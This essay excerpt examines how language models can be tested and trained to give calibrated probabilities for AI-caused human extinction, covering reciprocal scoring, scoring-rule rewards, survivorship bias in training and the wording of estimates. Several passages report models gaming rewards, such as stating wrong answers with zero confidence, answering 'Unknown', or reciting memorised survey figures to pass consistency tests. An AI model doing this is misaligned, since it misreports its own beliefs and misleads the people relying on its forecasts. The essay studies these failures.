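He and colleagues tested only the model's reasoning, without giving it new outside information. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* tests responses to news, using human forecasters as the standard. Yuan and colleagues compared the size and direction of the change in a model's probability after a news item with the change in the forecasters' probabilities. This method avoids rewarding a model for becoming certain about an unlikely event that later happened. But if people overreact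 to headlines about AI, a model would score well by overreacting in the same way.

A sound forecast of extinction can look biased, because researchers can only see how it changes if humanity survives. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance, with the same risk every year. If humanity is still here after 37 of the remaining 74 years, the estimate should have fallen to 5.1%. That fall is balanced by the 5.1% chance of extinction during the first 37 years, which would put the probability at 100% (0.949 × 5.1% + 0.051 × 100% ≈ 10%). Over a single year the fall is only about 0.1 points, so short tests are safer.

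### Predicting another skilled group

Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to work hard on questions that nobody can score against an outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. If you expect the other group to research the question carefully and without bias, your best guess at its median is your own best estimate of the truth.

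When forecasters are rewarded for matching each other, any number they all expect can serve equally well. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the work, and believes that careful people will reach the same answer. For extinction, an obvious number to settle on is the 5% or 10% from a well-known survey.

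Private knowledge causes a further problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article would score best by ignoring it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Larger groups don't help with secrets, so an engineer who has seen alarming behaviour in an unreleased AI system would still score best by leaving it out of the forecast.

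In their main test, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people predict ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered prizes to some for accuracy, to others for matching a panel of superforecasters, and to the rest at random. The typical scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. Rewarding people for matching the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that covered the whole range of each forecast.

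This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. It worked on those questions partly because superforecasters, whose typical score was −0.87, are good at them. Nobody knows whether any group is good at estimating extinction risk, and a person who perfectly predicts a group's mistaken estimate will make the same mistake.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for forecasts of catastrophe. It also suggests having forecasters predict which questions and explanations others will find useful. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. On extinction from AI, someone rewarded for predicting the tournament's superforecasters would have scored best by answering about 0.38%, and someone rewarded for predicting its AI experts by answering about 3%. The scores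 don't show which group was the better one to predict.

The method is even weaker for language models, because a model can predict a group's median by recalling published estimates, without assessing the risk itself.

### Which errors each test catches

| Test | Error it detects | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Contradictions between answers to related questions | Wrong estimates that fit together |
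| Bayesian truth serum and peer prediction | Dishonest or uninformative answers, if enough participants are honest | Sincere mistakes that participants share |
| Updating test | Changes of belief that someone could have predicted | A wrong starting point, and a refusal to change at all |
| Reciprocal scoring | Careless estimates that a skilled group wouldn't give | The skilled group's own mistakes, and knowledge that others lack |

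Failing a consistency check is more informative than passing one. If a model gives 10% for extinction and 80% for survival, at least one answer is wrong by at least 5 points, whatever the correct probabilities are. But a model could memorise the researchers' median of 5%, work out every related answer from it and never revise them. It would pass the consistency and updating tests, and could do well on the others if the rest of the panel had read the same survey. Its scores would be the same whether the risk was 0.1% or 50%.

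## How can a model be trained to state such probabilities?

Developers can train a model to forecast by rewarding probabilities that score well against actual outcomes. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This method needs known outcomes, so it can't be applied directly to a question like "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction this century?" The alternatives train the model to match a substitute for the missing outcome, such as a crowd's opinion.

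### Learning from questions that have resolved

Training doesn't have to wait for the future, because a model can forecast past events that it doesn't yet know about. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a training environment from 1,568 resolved questions on the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million dated news articles. In training of this kind, each round has five steps:

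1. The developer takes a resolved question, such as whether the United States would suspend or end its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026.
2. The model gets news from before a cut-off date, here 15 January 2026, and nothing later.
3. It reasons about the question several times and ends each attempt with a probability.
4. Software compares each probability with the outcome and computes a reward, such as minus the Brier score.
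5. Training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The tariff question comes from Turtel and colleagues, who use eight attempts per question. The example below shows step 5 with four attempts. Each figure is one attempt's reward minus the average reward of all four.

| Stated probability | If the event doesn't happen | If it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.051 | −0.224 |
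| 10% | +0.043 | −0.132 |
| 20% | +0.013 | +0.038 |
| 40% | −0.107 | +0.318 |

Training on a single question always pushes the model's stated probability towards that question's outcome. Training on many questions can calibrate the model because these pushes balance when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If training repeats the same questions too often, the model's probabilities may drift towards 0% and 100%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) discusses this risk.

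Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scoring rules as rewards. All five favour honest reporting, but they differ in how heavily they penalise errors at different points on the probability scale. The researchers trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others, of which 28.5% resolved "yes".

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
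| None (original model) | 0.186 | 11.0 points |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 |
| Extra weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 4.5 |
| Extra weight near 50% | 0.173 | 9.5 |

For comparison, answering 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. Every reward improved the model, and four of the five gave similar Brier scores. Turtel and colleagues used one base model and, for most rewards, a single training run, so the small differences between their scores may be due to chance.

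The choice of scoring rule could matter more for small risks than these averages suggest, because the Brier score barely penalises some errors in small probabilities that the logarithmic score penalises heavily. The experiment also rounded every probability below 0.1% up to 0.1% before scoring, so a model received the same score whether it stated a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million.

### OpenForecaster

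In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 forecasting questions. Most ask for a name or a place; one, for example, asks who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to produce OpenForecaster-8B.

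On the open-ended questions, the model gives an answer and the probability p that the answer is right. A Brier-based reward gives 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the average reward is 2cp − p². This is highest when the model states the true chance, p = c, and it then equals c². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore gets at most 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for writing "Unknown" with a probability of 0. A model trained on this reward alone wrote "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for each correct answer, which raises the average reward for the 10% guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

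On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier-based score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size. It also gave the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, which is even larger.

The results were weaker in an outside test. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,614 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Polymarket to compare the model before and after training. Its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 79.4%, and its Brier score improved from 0.185 to 0.157. But 83% of the questions resolved "no", so answering "no" every time would have been right more often, and giving a 17% probability every time would have scored a better 0.141. The model improved only a little at telling likely events from unlikely ones, as the chance that it rated a random "yes" event above a random "no" event rose from 63% to 66%.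 Much of the gain may therefore come from stating less extreme or generally lower probabilities, which is little evidence that the model understands the events better.

Chandak and colleagues also ran the ten consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. The table shows how average inconsistency changed after training, by the arbitrage measure and by a second measure that allows for random noise in the answers. Negative values mean the answers became more consistent.

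| Check | Arbitrage measure | Noise-adjusted measure |
|---|---|---|
| And | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | −33% | −17% |
| Conditional | −15% | −2% |
| Or | −12% | +28% |
| Negation | +46% | +37% |
| All ten together | −15% | −4% |

The paper's main text gives overall improvements of 44% and 19%, but its detailed results give 15% and 4%. Even the smaller gains are real progress for a model that got no reward for consistency.

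The model did worse on the negation check, which compares its probabilities for an event and its opposite, such as extinction and survival. Its average arbitrage score rose from 0.043 to 0.063. A model would score 0.043 if it gave an event 50% and its opposite 70%, and 0.063 if it gave them 50% and 74%. One possible cause is that most yes-or-no forecasting questions resolve "no", which could teach a model to give low probabilities to both an event and its opposite. Chandak and colleagues don't test this explanation.

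### Why extinction can't be one of the questions

Suppose a developer adds a question with a short deadline to the training set, such as "Will AI cause human extinction by the end of next month?" The developer can score the answer only if people are still alive, so every scored outcome is "no". Only the middle column in the table of four attempts ever applies, and every round of training pushes the model towards 0%.

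The fault is easier to see in a general formula. Let q be the true probability of an event and p the stated one. Suppose that a "yes" gets scored with probability a, and a "no" with probability b. The expected Brier loss is

aq(1 − p)² + b(1 − q)p².

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best answer in terms of odds:

p/(1 − p) = (a/b) × q/(1 − q).

When both outcomes are equally likely to be scored, a equals b and the best answer is the honest one. For extinction, a is 0 and b is 1, which leaves (1 − q)p² and makes 0% the best answer whatever the true risk. Another proper scoring rule wouldn't help, because the best answer under any of them is the share of "yes" among scored cases, which is zero here.

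Leaving extinction questions out of the training set avoids this push but teaches the model nothing about the risk. The model would have to apply what it learned from questions about elections and tariffs, including that dramatic events seldom happen. The scoring problem is negligible for lesser catastrophes, because the survivors of a war or pandemic that kills millions can still score the forecasts.

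### Late and vague questions

The same formula applies to milder cases. The question "Will a crewed mission land on Mars by 2040?" would resolve "yes" as soon as a mission landed, but it can't resolve "no" until 2040. If a developer in 2030 trains on every question that has resolved so far, the training set can include questions like this only if the answer was "yes". Then b is 0, and the best answer in training is 100%. The developer can avoid this error by using only questions whose deadlines have passed, but that excludes nearly all the long-range ones.

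When a question is vague, people may agree more readily on one outcome than on the other. Suppose a true "yes" gets a clear verdict half as often as a true "no", and the developer discards the unclear cases. This halves the odds of "yes" in the remaining data, so a model trained on that data should learn to answer 5.3% when the true probability is 10%. Correcting for this requires knowing how many of the discarded cases were really "yes".

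Lee and colleagues suggest using a later forecast as the label when the outcome is missing. A model might forecast in January, and training would reward it for coming close to a market price in June, or to its own forecast after reading six months of news. They think this could work even for questions such as whether ChatGPT had a positive impact on English education. The later forecast contains information the earlier one lacked, so the model could learn to anticipate news, but they did not test the proposal. For extinction, if a model's later forecasts are always 10% because it has read the same surveys, training would push its earlier forecasts to 10% too.

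### Learning from human forecasts

A model can be trained on human forecasts, which are available before a question resolves and can be better training targets than outcomes. If an event has a 10% chance, its outcome, scored as 0% or 100%, misses the true probability by 10 or 90 points, and the average squared error is 0.09. A crowd forecast that is off by 5 points has a squared error of only 0.0025. The average outcome of 36 similar events would be about as accurate as that forecast, but a rare kind of event may not have 36 similar cases.

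Dai and colleagues trained a small language model, the *Beta-Bernoulli calibrator*, to correct another model's forecasts. It takes a question and the other model's forecast, and returns a distribution over possible probabilities, built from five Beta distributions. The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and its width represents uncertainty. Training rewards both a mean that fits the outcome and a distribution that fits the spread of human forecasts.

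The calibrator improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. The width of its distribution predicted the size of the errors better than the models' stated confidence did. Training on human forecasts alone worked as well as training on both forecasts and outcomes, which seems promising for questions that never resolve.

There are two reasons for caution. More than half the training questions came from Polymarket, where the "human forecasts" were market prices over the whole life of the question. Prices shortly before the end often nearly reveal the outcome, so training that was supposed to exclude outcomes still included much information about them. The crowd was also very accurate, with a Brier score of 0.085 on the training questions, against an average of 0.196 for the language models.

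When Dai and colleagues raised every human forecast in the training data by 10 points, the calibration error for Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 3.6 to 10.9 points. Lowering the forecasts by 10 points did no harm, but only because most of the test questions resolved "no". Researchers can discover that the crowd was biased, at least on questions that have resolved.

When a model is trained to match a group's forecasts of extinction, its answer depends largely on which group the developer chooses. Training on the tournament's superforecasters would teach a model to state about 0.4%, while training on the tournament's AI experts would teach it to state about 3%. A calibrator that closely matched the 2023 survey of AI researchers and reported the mean would give about 16%, more than three times their median answer. This training is reasonable if the developer wants the model to report what a group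 believes, but the model's agreement with that group would then be no evidence that the group is right.

### Rewarding coherence and agreement

A developer can also reward a model for giving probabilities that are consistent with each other. But consistent probabilities can still be wrong, so this reward alone doesn't favor a 10% probability of extinction over a 50% one.

Coherence becomes more useful when some of the related questions resolve. Lee and colleagues propose extra rewards for related questions, though again without an experiment. For example, the forecaster who gave a serious loss-of-control incident by 2030 a 26% chance put the risk of extinction at 15.45% if it happens and 1.45% if it doesn't, which made her overall risk 5.1%. If training on resolved questions showed that she gives such incidents twice the probability she should, she would lower the 26% to 13%, and coherence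 would then require an overall risk of 3.3%. Outcomes can therefore correct part of an extinction estimate. They wouldn't change the 15.45% or the 1.45%, and people who disagree about extinction mostly disagree about numbers like those.

Peer prediction could also supply a reward, since it scores a model's answer by how well it helps predict other models' answers. Using that score for training adds a danger, because the models change in response to the reward, and a group trained together could learn to give the same number without good reason for it.

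### Rewarding honest confidence where answers exist

Another approach is to teach a model to judge its own confidence on questions with known answers, and hope that it can then do the same on questions without them. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced this approach in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). They wanted models to be calibrated even on statements that no one yet knows to be true or false, such as economic forecasts and open problems in science.

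"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" (Lin et al., 2022) describes training GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic problems. Each example showed a problem, GPT-3's own answer, and a confidence equal to how often GPT-3 solved problems of that type. The skill carried over only partly to two new kinds of arithmetic problem. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the average calibration error was 16 percentage points, compared with 31 for always stating the one confidence level that best fit the training problems. On multiplication and division, the model's error was 19 points, which was worse than the 8.5 from stating that fixed level.

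Lin and colleagues also point out that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without holding the beliefs it states. They chose arithmetic partly to rule this out, because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses in arithmetic are so different from a human's. Imitation can't be ruled out this way for questions about extinction, because the training text is full of human estimates to imitate.

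Later work uses reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give a point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. OpenForecaster's reward for open-ended questions builds on theirs. The point for correctness matters because, under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong with 0% confidence, while an answer with an honest 60% confidence would lose 0.24 on average. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that models do learn this strategy on some questions in ordinary datasets when the reward permits it. They also identify which rewards rule it out, and find that some of these tend to produce more overconfidence than others.

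The table shows trained models' calibration error, in percentage points, on questions close to their training and on other questions. The last two models are forecasters, and their figures come from Dai and colleagues. Lightning Rod Labs is the company where Turtel works. Kalshi is a prediction market, and more than half the test questions from it were about finance.

| Training | Test questions | Before | After |
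|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, questions about text passages | Same kind | 53 | 3 |
| | Six other datasets | 40 | 21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Mathematics | 39 | 10 |
| | Five other datasets | 45 | 25 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | Metaculus and Polymarket | 16 | 8 |
| | Kalshi | 12 | 9 |
| Lightning Rod Labs' 32-billion-parameter forecaster | Metaculus and Polymarket | 11 | 5 |
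| | Kalshi | 10 | 16 |

Improvements in calibration usually carry over partly to new kinds of questions, but they shrink as the questions differ more from those used in training. For one forecaster, the improvement reversed between two test sets, even though both consisted of ordinary short-range questions. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that errors in new domains often remain high and that their model can be very confident in answers that contradict each other. Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasts also improved calibration on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

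None of these studies tests whether calibration carries over to unprecedented events, and there is reason to doubt that it would. In arithmetic, a model is uncertain only because it may have made a mistake. A forecaster also has to allow for chance in the world, as Dai and colleagues point out, and for extinction it has to judge whether its whole understanding of the situation is wrong. Practice at noticing its own arithmetic mistakes may not help a model much with that.

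Small probabilities are also difficult to train. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning can only work with confidence levels that the model already produces. If the model states 10% in all eight attempts, the rewards are equal and training changes nothing. The paper's remedy is to first train the model on examples that span the whole confidence scale. In 2022, GPT-3 similarly seemed to state only percentages that had appeared in its training examples. A model that has never had a reason to write "0.3%" may not do so when asked about the probability of extinction.

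### What human ratings do to confidence

Most chatbots also go through *preference training*, in which people or other models compare answers and training favours the ones they prefer. If raters like answers that sound sure, a model can learn to sound sure whether or not it is right.

Damani and colleagues cite studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, but also one which found that, after preference training, the confidence a model writes is better calibrated than its token probabilities. Training may therefore harm the calibration of token probabilities more than that of the numbers users read.

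Their own experiment shows that a model can become overconfident without being trained on human ratings. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it got 63% of the questions about text passages right, with a calibration error of 37 points. On other datasets it got 54% right, with an error of 46 points. In both cases accuracy and calibration error add up to 100, as they would if the model claimed near-certainty every time. Changing the reward helped far more than asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before answering, which helped only slightly. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also reports better calibration from a different change to the training, with little or no loss of accuracy.

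Researchers can detect overconfidence and train against it when a question's answer can be checked. For questions about extinction, raters can only judge whether a probability seems reasonable to them. A model could therefore learn to say 5% because raters find 1% complacent and 30% alarmist. This would resemble value leakage, except that the preference would come from the raters.

### Training on written norms

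Developers can also write a document describing how a model should behave and train the model to follow it, often with another model grading its answers. Anthropic, for example, asks for calibrated uncertainty in its published constitution for Claude.

A norm can cover things a grader can check without knowing the outcome. It could require a model to say whether its extinction estimate comes from a survey or from its own reasoning, to give probabilities of extinction and survival that add up to 100%, and to give worried and sceptical users the same estimate. Outcome rewards can't teach a model to name its sources, because a forecast scores the same with or without them.

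A norm like "be calibrated" is harder to train on because the grader needs its own estimate to decide whether 10% is too high. A grader that draws on the same surveys as the model will tend to approve the model's numbers. The model might also learn to add cautious wording without changing its probability. None of the experiments in this section trained a model on written norms, so they provide no evidence about how well such training works for forecasts of any kind.

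## Should the answer be a number, a range, words or a refusal?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version lists predictions of future states among the causes of uncertainty and asks for more explicit caution when the stakes are high. It ranks the possible results from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

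By default, the model should hedge with ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. When it is unsure of a quantity, it should give a round number or a range. For example, it may answer a question about ice-age extinctions with "100-150 species" but not "127 species".

Someone who asks "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction this century?" has arguably asked for a percentage. The percentage would be the answer itself, rather than a hedge like the one in "I'm 80% sure it was 1987". The default seems to be meant mainly for hedges, so "about 5%" would be acceptable here, but "4.7%" would not.

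OpenAI has revised the document three times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't mention these passages in describing the revision of 18 August 2026. The chapter that contained them, "Seek the truth together", was still there in August, according to a comparison of versions in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report. On 29 October, OpenAI replaced the old chapters with five values and dropped most of its detailed rules on style. Honesty still includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) describes the new version as similar to the old one overall. The general principle has therefore survived, but these sources don't establish whether the advice against percentages or the ranking did.

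### What the ranking would reward

The ranking makes sense for a question like the population of Paraguay. To apply it to a forecast, suppose that a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.5, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −2. If an answer has a probability q of being right, the expected scores are

confident: q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2

hedged: 0.5q − 0.5(1 − q) = q − 0.5.

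Hedging beats silence when q is above 50%, and confidence beats hedging when q is above 75%.

Suppose a model puts the risk of extinction at 10%. The answer "No, AI won't cause human extinction this century" has a 90% chance of being right, so the model would score best by stating it flatly, and the user would never hear about the 10%. Other point values would move the thresholds, but the problem is the same as with the biased coin, where a model that gets credit for correct guesses should always say "heads". The answer could also never be marked wrong, because nobody would be alive to mark it if extinction happened.

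The ranking therefore has to be based on something other than the outcome. Some parts of an answer can be right or wrong today, but which parts depends on what the model is doing when it gives a number.

### Reporting, estimating and supposing

A model that writes "5%" could be doing any of three things, which philosophers of language would call different speech acts.

| What the model is doing | Example | What would make it wrong |
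|---|---|---|
| Reporting what experts say | "The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey said 5%." | The survey found something else, or asked a different question |
| Giving its own estimate | "I'd put it at about 5%." | The model doesn't use that number anywhere else |
| Stating what assumptions imply | "If there's a 20% chance that people lose control of AI, and a 25% chance that this kills everyone, that route gives 5%." | The arithmetic is wrong |

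Reporting someone else's estimate is the easiest answer to check, but it can mislead even when it is accurate. The 2023 survey asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline, so its 5% doesn't answer the question about extinction this century. The choice of source matters even more, because a model could truthfully report 0.38% from the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament or 3% from the tournament's AI experts, and the two figures would leave a user with very different impressions. A model could therefore express an opinion through its choice of source, even if it gives no estimate of its own.

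A model's own estimate is harder to identify. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains it tracked how concentrated their answers were on one option. If forecasts work the same way, a model that repeats a memorised survey figure of 5% every time could express great confidence in it, though repetition is no evidence that the figure is right.

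We can still check whether the model is sincere without waiting until 2100. An answer counts as an estimate if the model gives roughly the same one to a worried user and a sceptical one, if it is consistent with the model's answer about survival, and if the model relies on it when giving advice. Suppose a model tells a user that the risk is 1%, then recommends a policy using a calculation that makes sense only at 10%. At least one of those statements misrepresents the probability the model is working with.

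A conditional statement commits the model to very little, so people who disagree can still use it. A sceptic and a worried user can each replace the 20% and 25% with their own estimates. But a reader may drop the "if" and repeat that "the chatbot calculated 5%", which presents someone's assumptions as a finding.

Everyday phrasing can obscure whose estimate a probability is. "The risk is around 5%" doesn't identify a source, and "experts estimate 5%" sounds like the model's own answer when it follows a direct question. Adding "I'd put it at" or "the survey found" makes the source clear in three or four words.

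### The case for a number

Numbers can be compared. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% differ by a factor of about eight, but both groups could sincerely call extinction "very unlikely" and appear to agree. Consistency checks also need numbers, because "unlikely" and "probably not" can't be added together. Decisions need them too. If a policy is worth its cost only when the risk exceeds 0.01%, the answer "very unlikely" doesn't show whether the model's estimate is above or below that threshold.

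There is evidence that fine distinctions between probabilities carry information on ordinary questions. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts into a few broad bands, like those behind the phrases that intelligence analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. But those questions had known outcomes, and many had useful precedents, so the result doesn't show that a model can tell a 3% risk of extinction from a 5% one.

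The usual objection to numbers is false precision. Repeated answers to Kauk's question had a standard deviation of roughly 4 points, so a chatbot that answers 7.3% might answer 4% or 11% on the next run. The ".3" is noise, and even the 7 is doubtful. Rounding deals with this part of the problem. Small risks should be rounded to steps that grow by a roughly constant ratio, such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. Rounding to the nearest of these changes an estimate by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the disagreement between the tournament's two groups.

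Even a rounded probability like "10%" doesn't show what it is based on. A 10% chance of rain comes from a method with thousands of scored forecasts, while a 10% chance of extinction may come from a survey and a few arguments. The model therefore has to state the basis for its number separately.

Some numbers are also ambiguous. In 1999, Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin reported that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. A model that gives a 50% probability of extinction should make clear whether this is its actual estimate or it has no basis for one.

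### What people hear in "unlikely"

Words sound more natural than numbers, and they don't imply that someone measured the probability. But the writer and the reader may have very different percentages in mind for the same word.

In the best-known case, from 1951, CIA analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A State Department official told him he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. They had debated and approved the sentence without noticing that they meant different odds by it.

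Intelligence agencies and scientific bodies have since published scales that fix the meaning of each phrase, but the scales differ. The table shows the narrowest phrase that covers each probability on the scales of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the American and British intelligence communities.

| Probability | IPCC | American intelligence | British intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
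| 0.38% | Exceptionally unlikely | None (the lowest band starts at 1%) | Remote chance |
| 3% | Extremely unlikely | Almost no chance | Remote chance |
| 10% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

A 3% risk of human extinction is "almost no chance" on the American scale, but few people who believed in that risk would describe it this way. On the British scale, the same phrase covers both the superforecasters' estimate and the experts', which hides most of their disagreement.

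Readers don't always follow a published scale when they interpret probability words. In a 2009 study, David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probabilities the authors meant. The IPCC defines "very likely" as above 90% and "very unlikely" as below 10%, but the volunteers' figures were typically closer to 50% and varied with their views on climate change. A later study with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries found the same tendency towards 50%. In both studies, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the phrase. This suggests that a model should put a number next to "unlikely", even if the word is defined elsewhere.

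If the same effect applies to extinction, readers may take "very unlikely" to mean 15% or 20% when the model's estimate is 1%. The severity of extinction could widen that gap, because Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people attach a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is more severe. Other experiments have found that people also adjust for how common they think the event is. A reader who thinks extinction is science fiction could therefore read "unlikely" as practically zero, while a frightened reader could read it as one in four.

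Phrases that convey similar probabilities can also suggest opposite conclusions. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed in 1999 that people were much more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of working than one whose success was "quite uncertain", although they gave the two phrases about the same probability. A model whose estimate is 10% could say "There is a real possibility that AI will cause extinction", which sounds like a warning, or "It is doubtful that AI will cause extinction", which sounds reassuring. A model's bias could therefore affect which phrase it uses, and comparing its percentages would not reveal this.

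Language models are fairly good at interpreting phrases such as "unlikely". Catarina Belem and colleagues reported in 2024 that seven of ten models assigned probabilities to them much as people do. However, the models were asked what a speaker believed, and whether the speaker's claim was true affected their answers far more than it affected people's. A model summarising an expert who calls an event "unlikely" might therefore replace the expert's view with one closer to its own. The way a model words its own confidence also matters, because *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people rely on a model more or less depending on how confident it seems.

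### What a range around a probability means

A 90% interval is normally given for a quantity that people can measure. If a forecaster gives many such intervals for the populations of countries, about 90% of them should contain the true figure. A range around the probability of extinction can't have this meaning, because the event will either happen (100%) or not happen (0%), and a range of 2% to 20% contains neither value.

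The range must therefore describe one of several other things. The first two rows of the table describe the forecaster from earlier, who averages a reassuring view and an alarming one to reach 5.1%. The other rows describe the survey and a chatbot asked Kauk's question.

| What the 90% range covers | Range | When anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk, on the views she thinks possible | 0.1% to 50% | Perhaps never |
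| Her own estimate after 2030, without or with a serious loss-of-control incident by then | 1.5% to 15% | 2030 |
| AI researchers' answers in the 2023 survey | 0% to 70% | Now |
| Repeated answers from one chatbot that averages 10% | About 3% to 17% | Now |

All four are reasonable things to report, but a user who sees only "90% interval: 1.5% to 15%" can't tell which one it is. An imprecise probability would be a fifth, though it has no 90% level. The last row is the least useful, since a model that always repeats a memorised 10% would have no spread.

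The second row covers how far the estimate might move. A model can express this usefully by saying, "I'm at about 5% now, but a serious incident before 2030 would take me to about 15%." Across many questions, researchers could test whether 90% of a model's later estimates fall within the ranges it gave. This would measure how well the model predicts its own future estimates, without anyone needing to know whether the events happened, although a model could pass by stating wide ranges or by never changing its estimates.

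Under the first two meanings, the range also has to fit the number. If the number is the average over the possibilities and the range leaves out 5% at each end, the upper end can't be more than 20 times the number. Values at or above the upper end have at least a 5% chance, so they alone add at least 5% of the upper end to the average. The answer "0.1%, with a 90% range of 0.01% to 5%" is therefore inconsistent, since 20 times 0.1% is only 2%. The 0.1% may be a median instead, but then the model should have labelled it as one.

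A range with no central number is riskier. Many readers will take the midpoint, and the midpoint of 0.1% to 50% is about 25%, five times the forecaster's estimate. Others will remember whichever end suits them. Models also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, as Lorenz and Fritz found on cybersecurity benchmarks with known answers.

Adding a range need not reduce readers' trust much. In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving numerical ranges around facts, such as unemployment figures, lowered trust only slightly, and that vague verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it more. Those facts had true values, so the result may not apply to a probability.

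### Declining and evading

A model can also decline to give an estimate. Some people think no number is justified for an unprecedented event. A model that takes this position can defend it honestly by explaining why, then telling the user what forecasters have said and what they disagree about.

"I can't estimate that" is usually false, since nearly every model gave a figure when Kauk's prompt required one. "I can produce a figure, but I don't think it would mean much" is accurate, as is "My developer has told me not to give one" if that is the reason.

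Two examples from OpenAI help show when a model should decline to answer. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of an uncommon word. The model should say "I'm not sure" and suggest a tool that gives the exact answer, because a guess would almost certainly be wrong. In the other, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. No official explanation exists, but OpenAI still counts "it's hard to say" as a violation. The model should pass on what reports suggest, offer its own possible reasons separately, and add that neither company has confirmed anything.

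Extinction is closer to the second example. There is some evidence, though it is weak and contested, and there is no tool the model could send the user to instead. If the model refuses, someone deciding whether to change career or support a law will still act on some rough idea of the risk, and may take the refusal as a sign that the risk is negligible or that the model is withholding information.

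A vague question is also a poor reason to refuse. If a user asks whether AI will "end badly", the model can ask what they mean, or say it takes this to mean human extinction by 2100 and answer that question.

### The developer's stake

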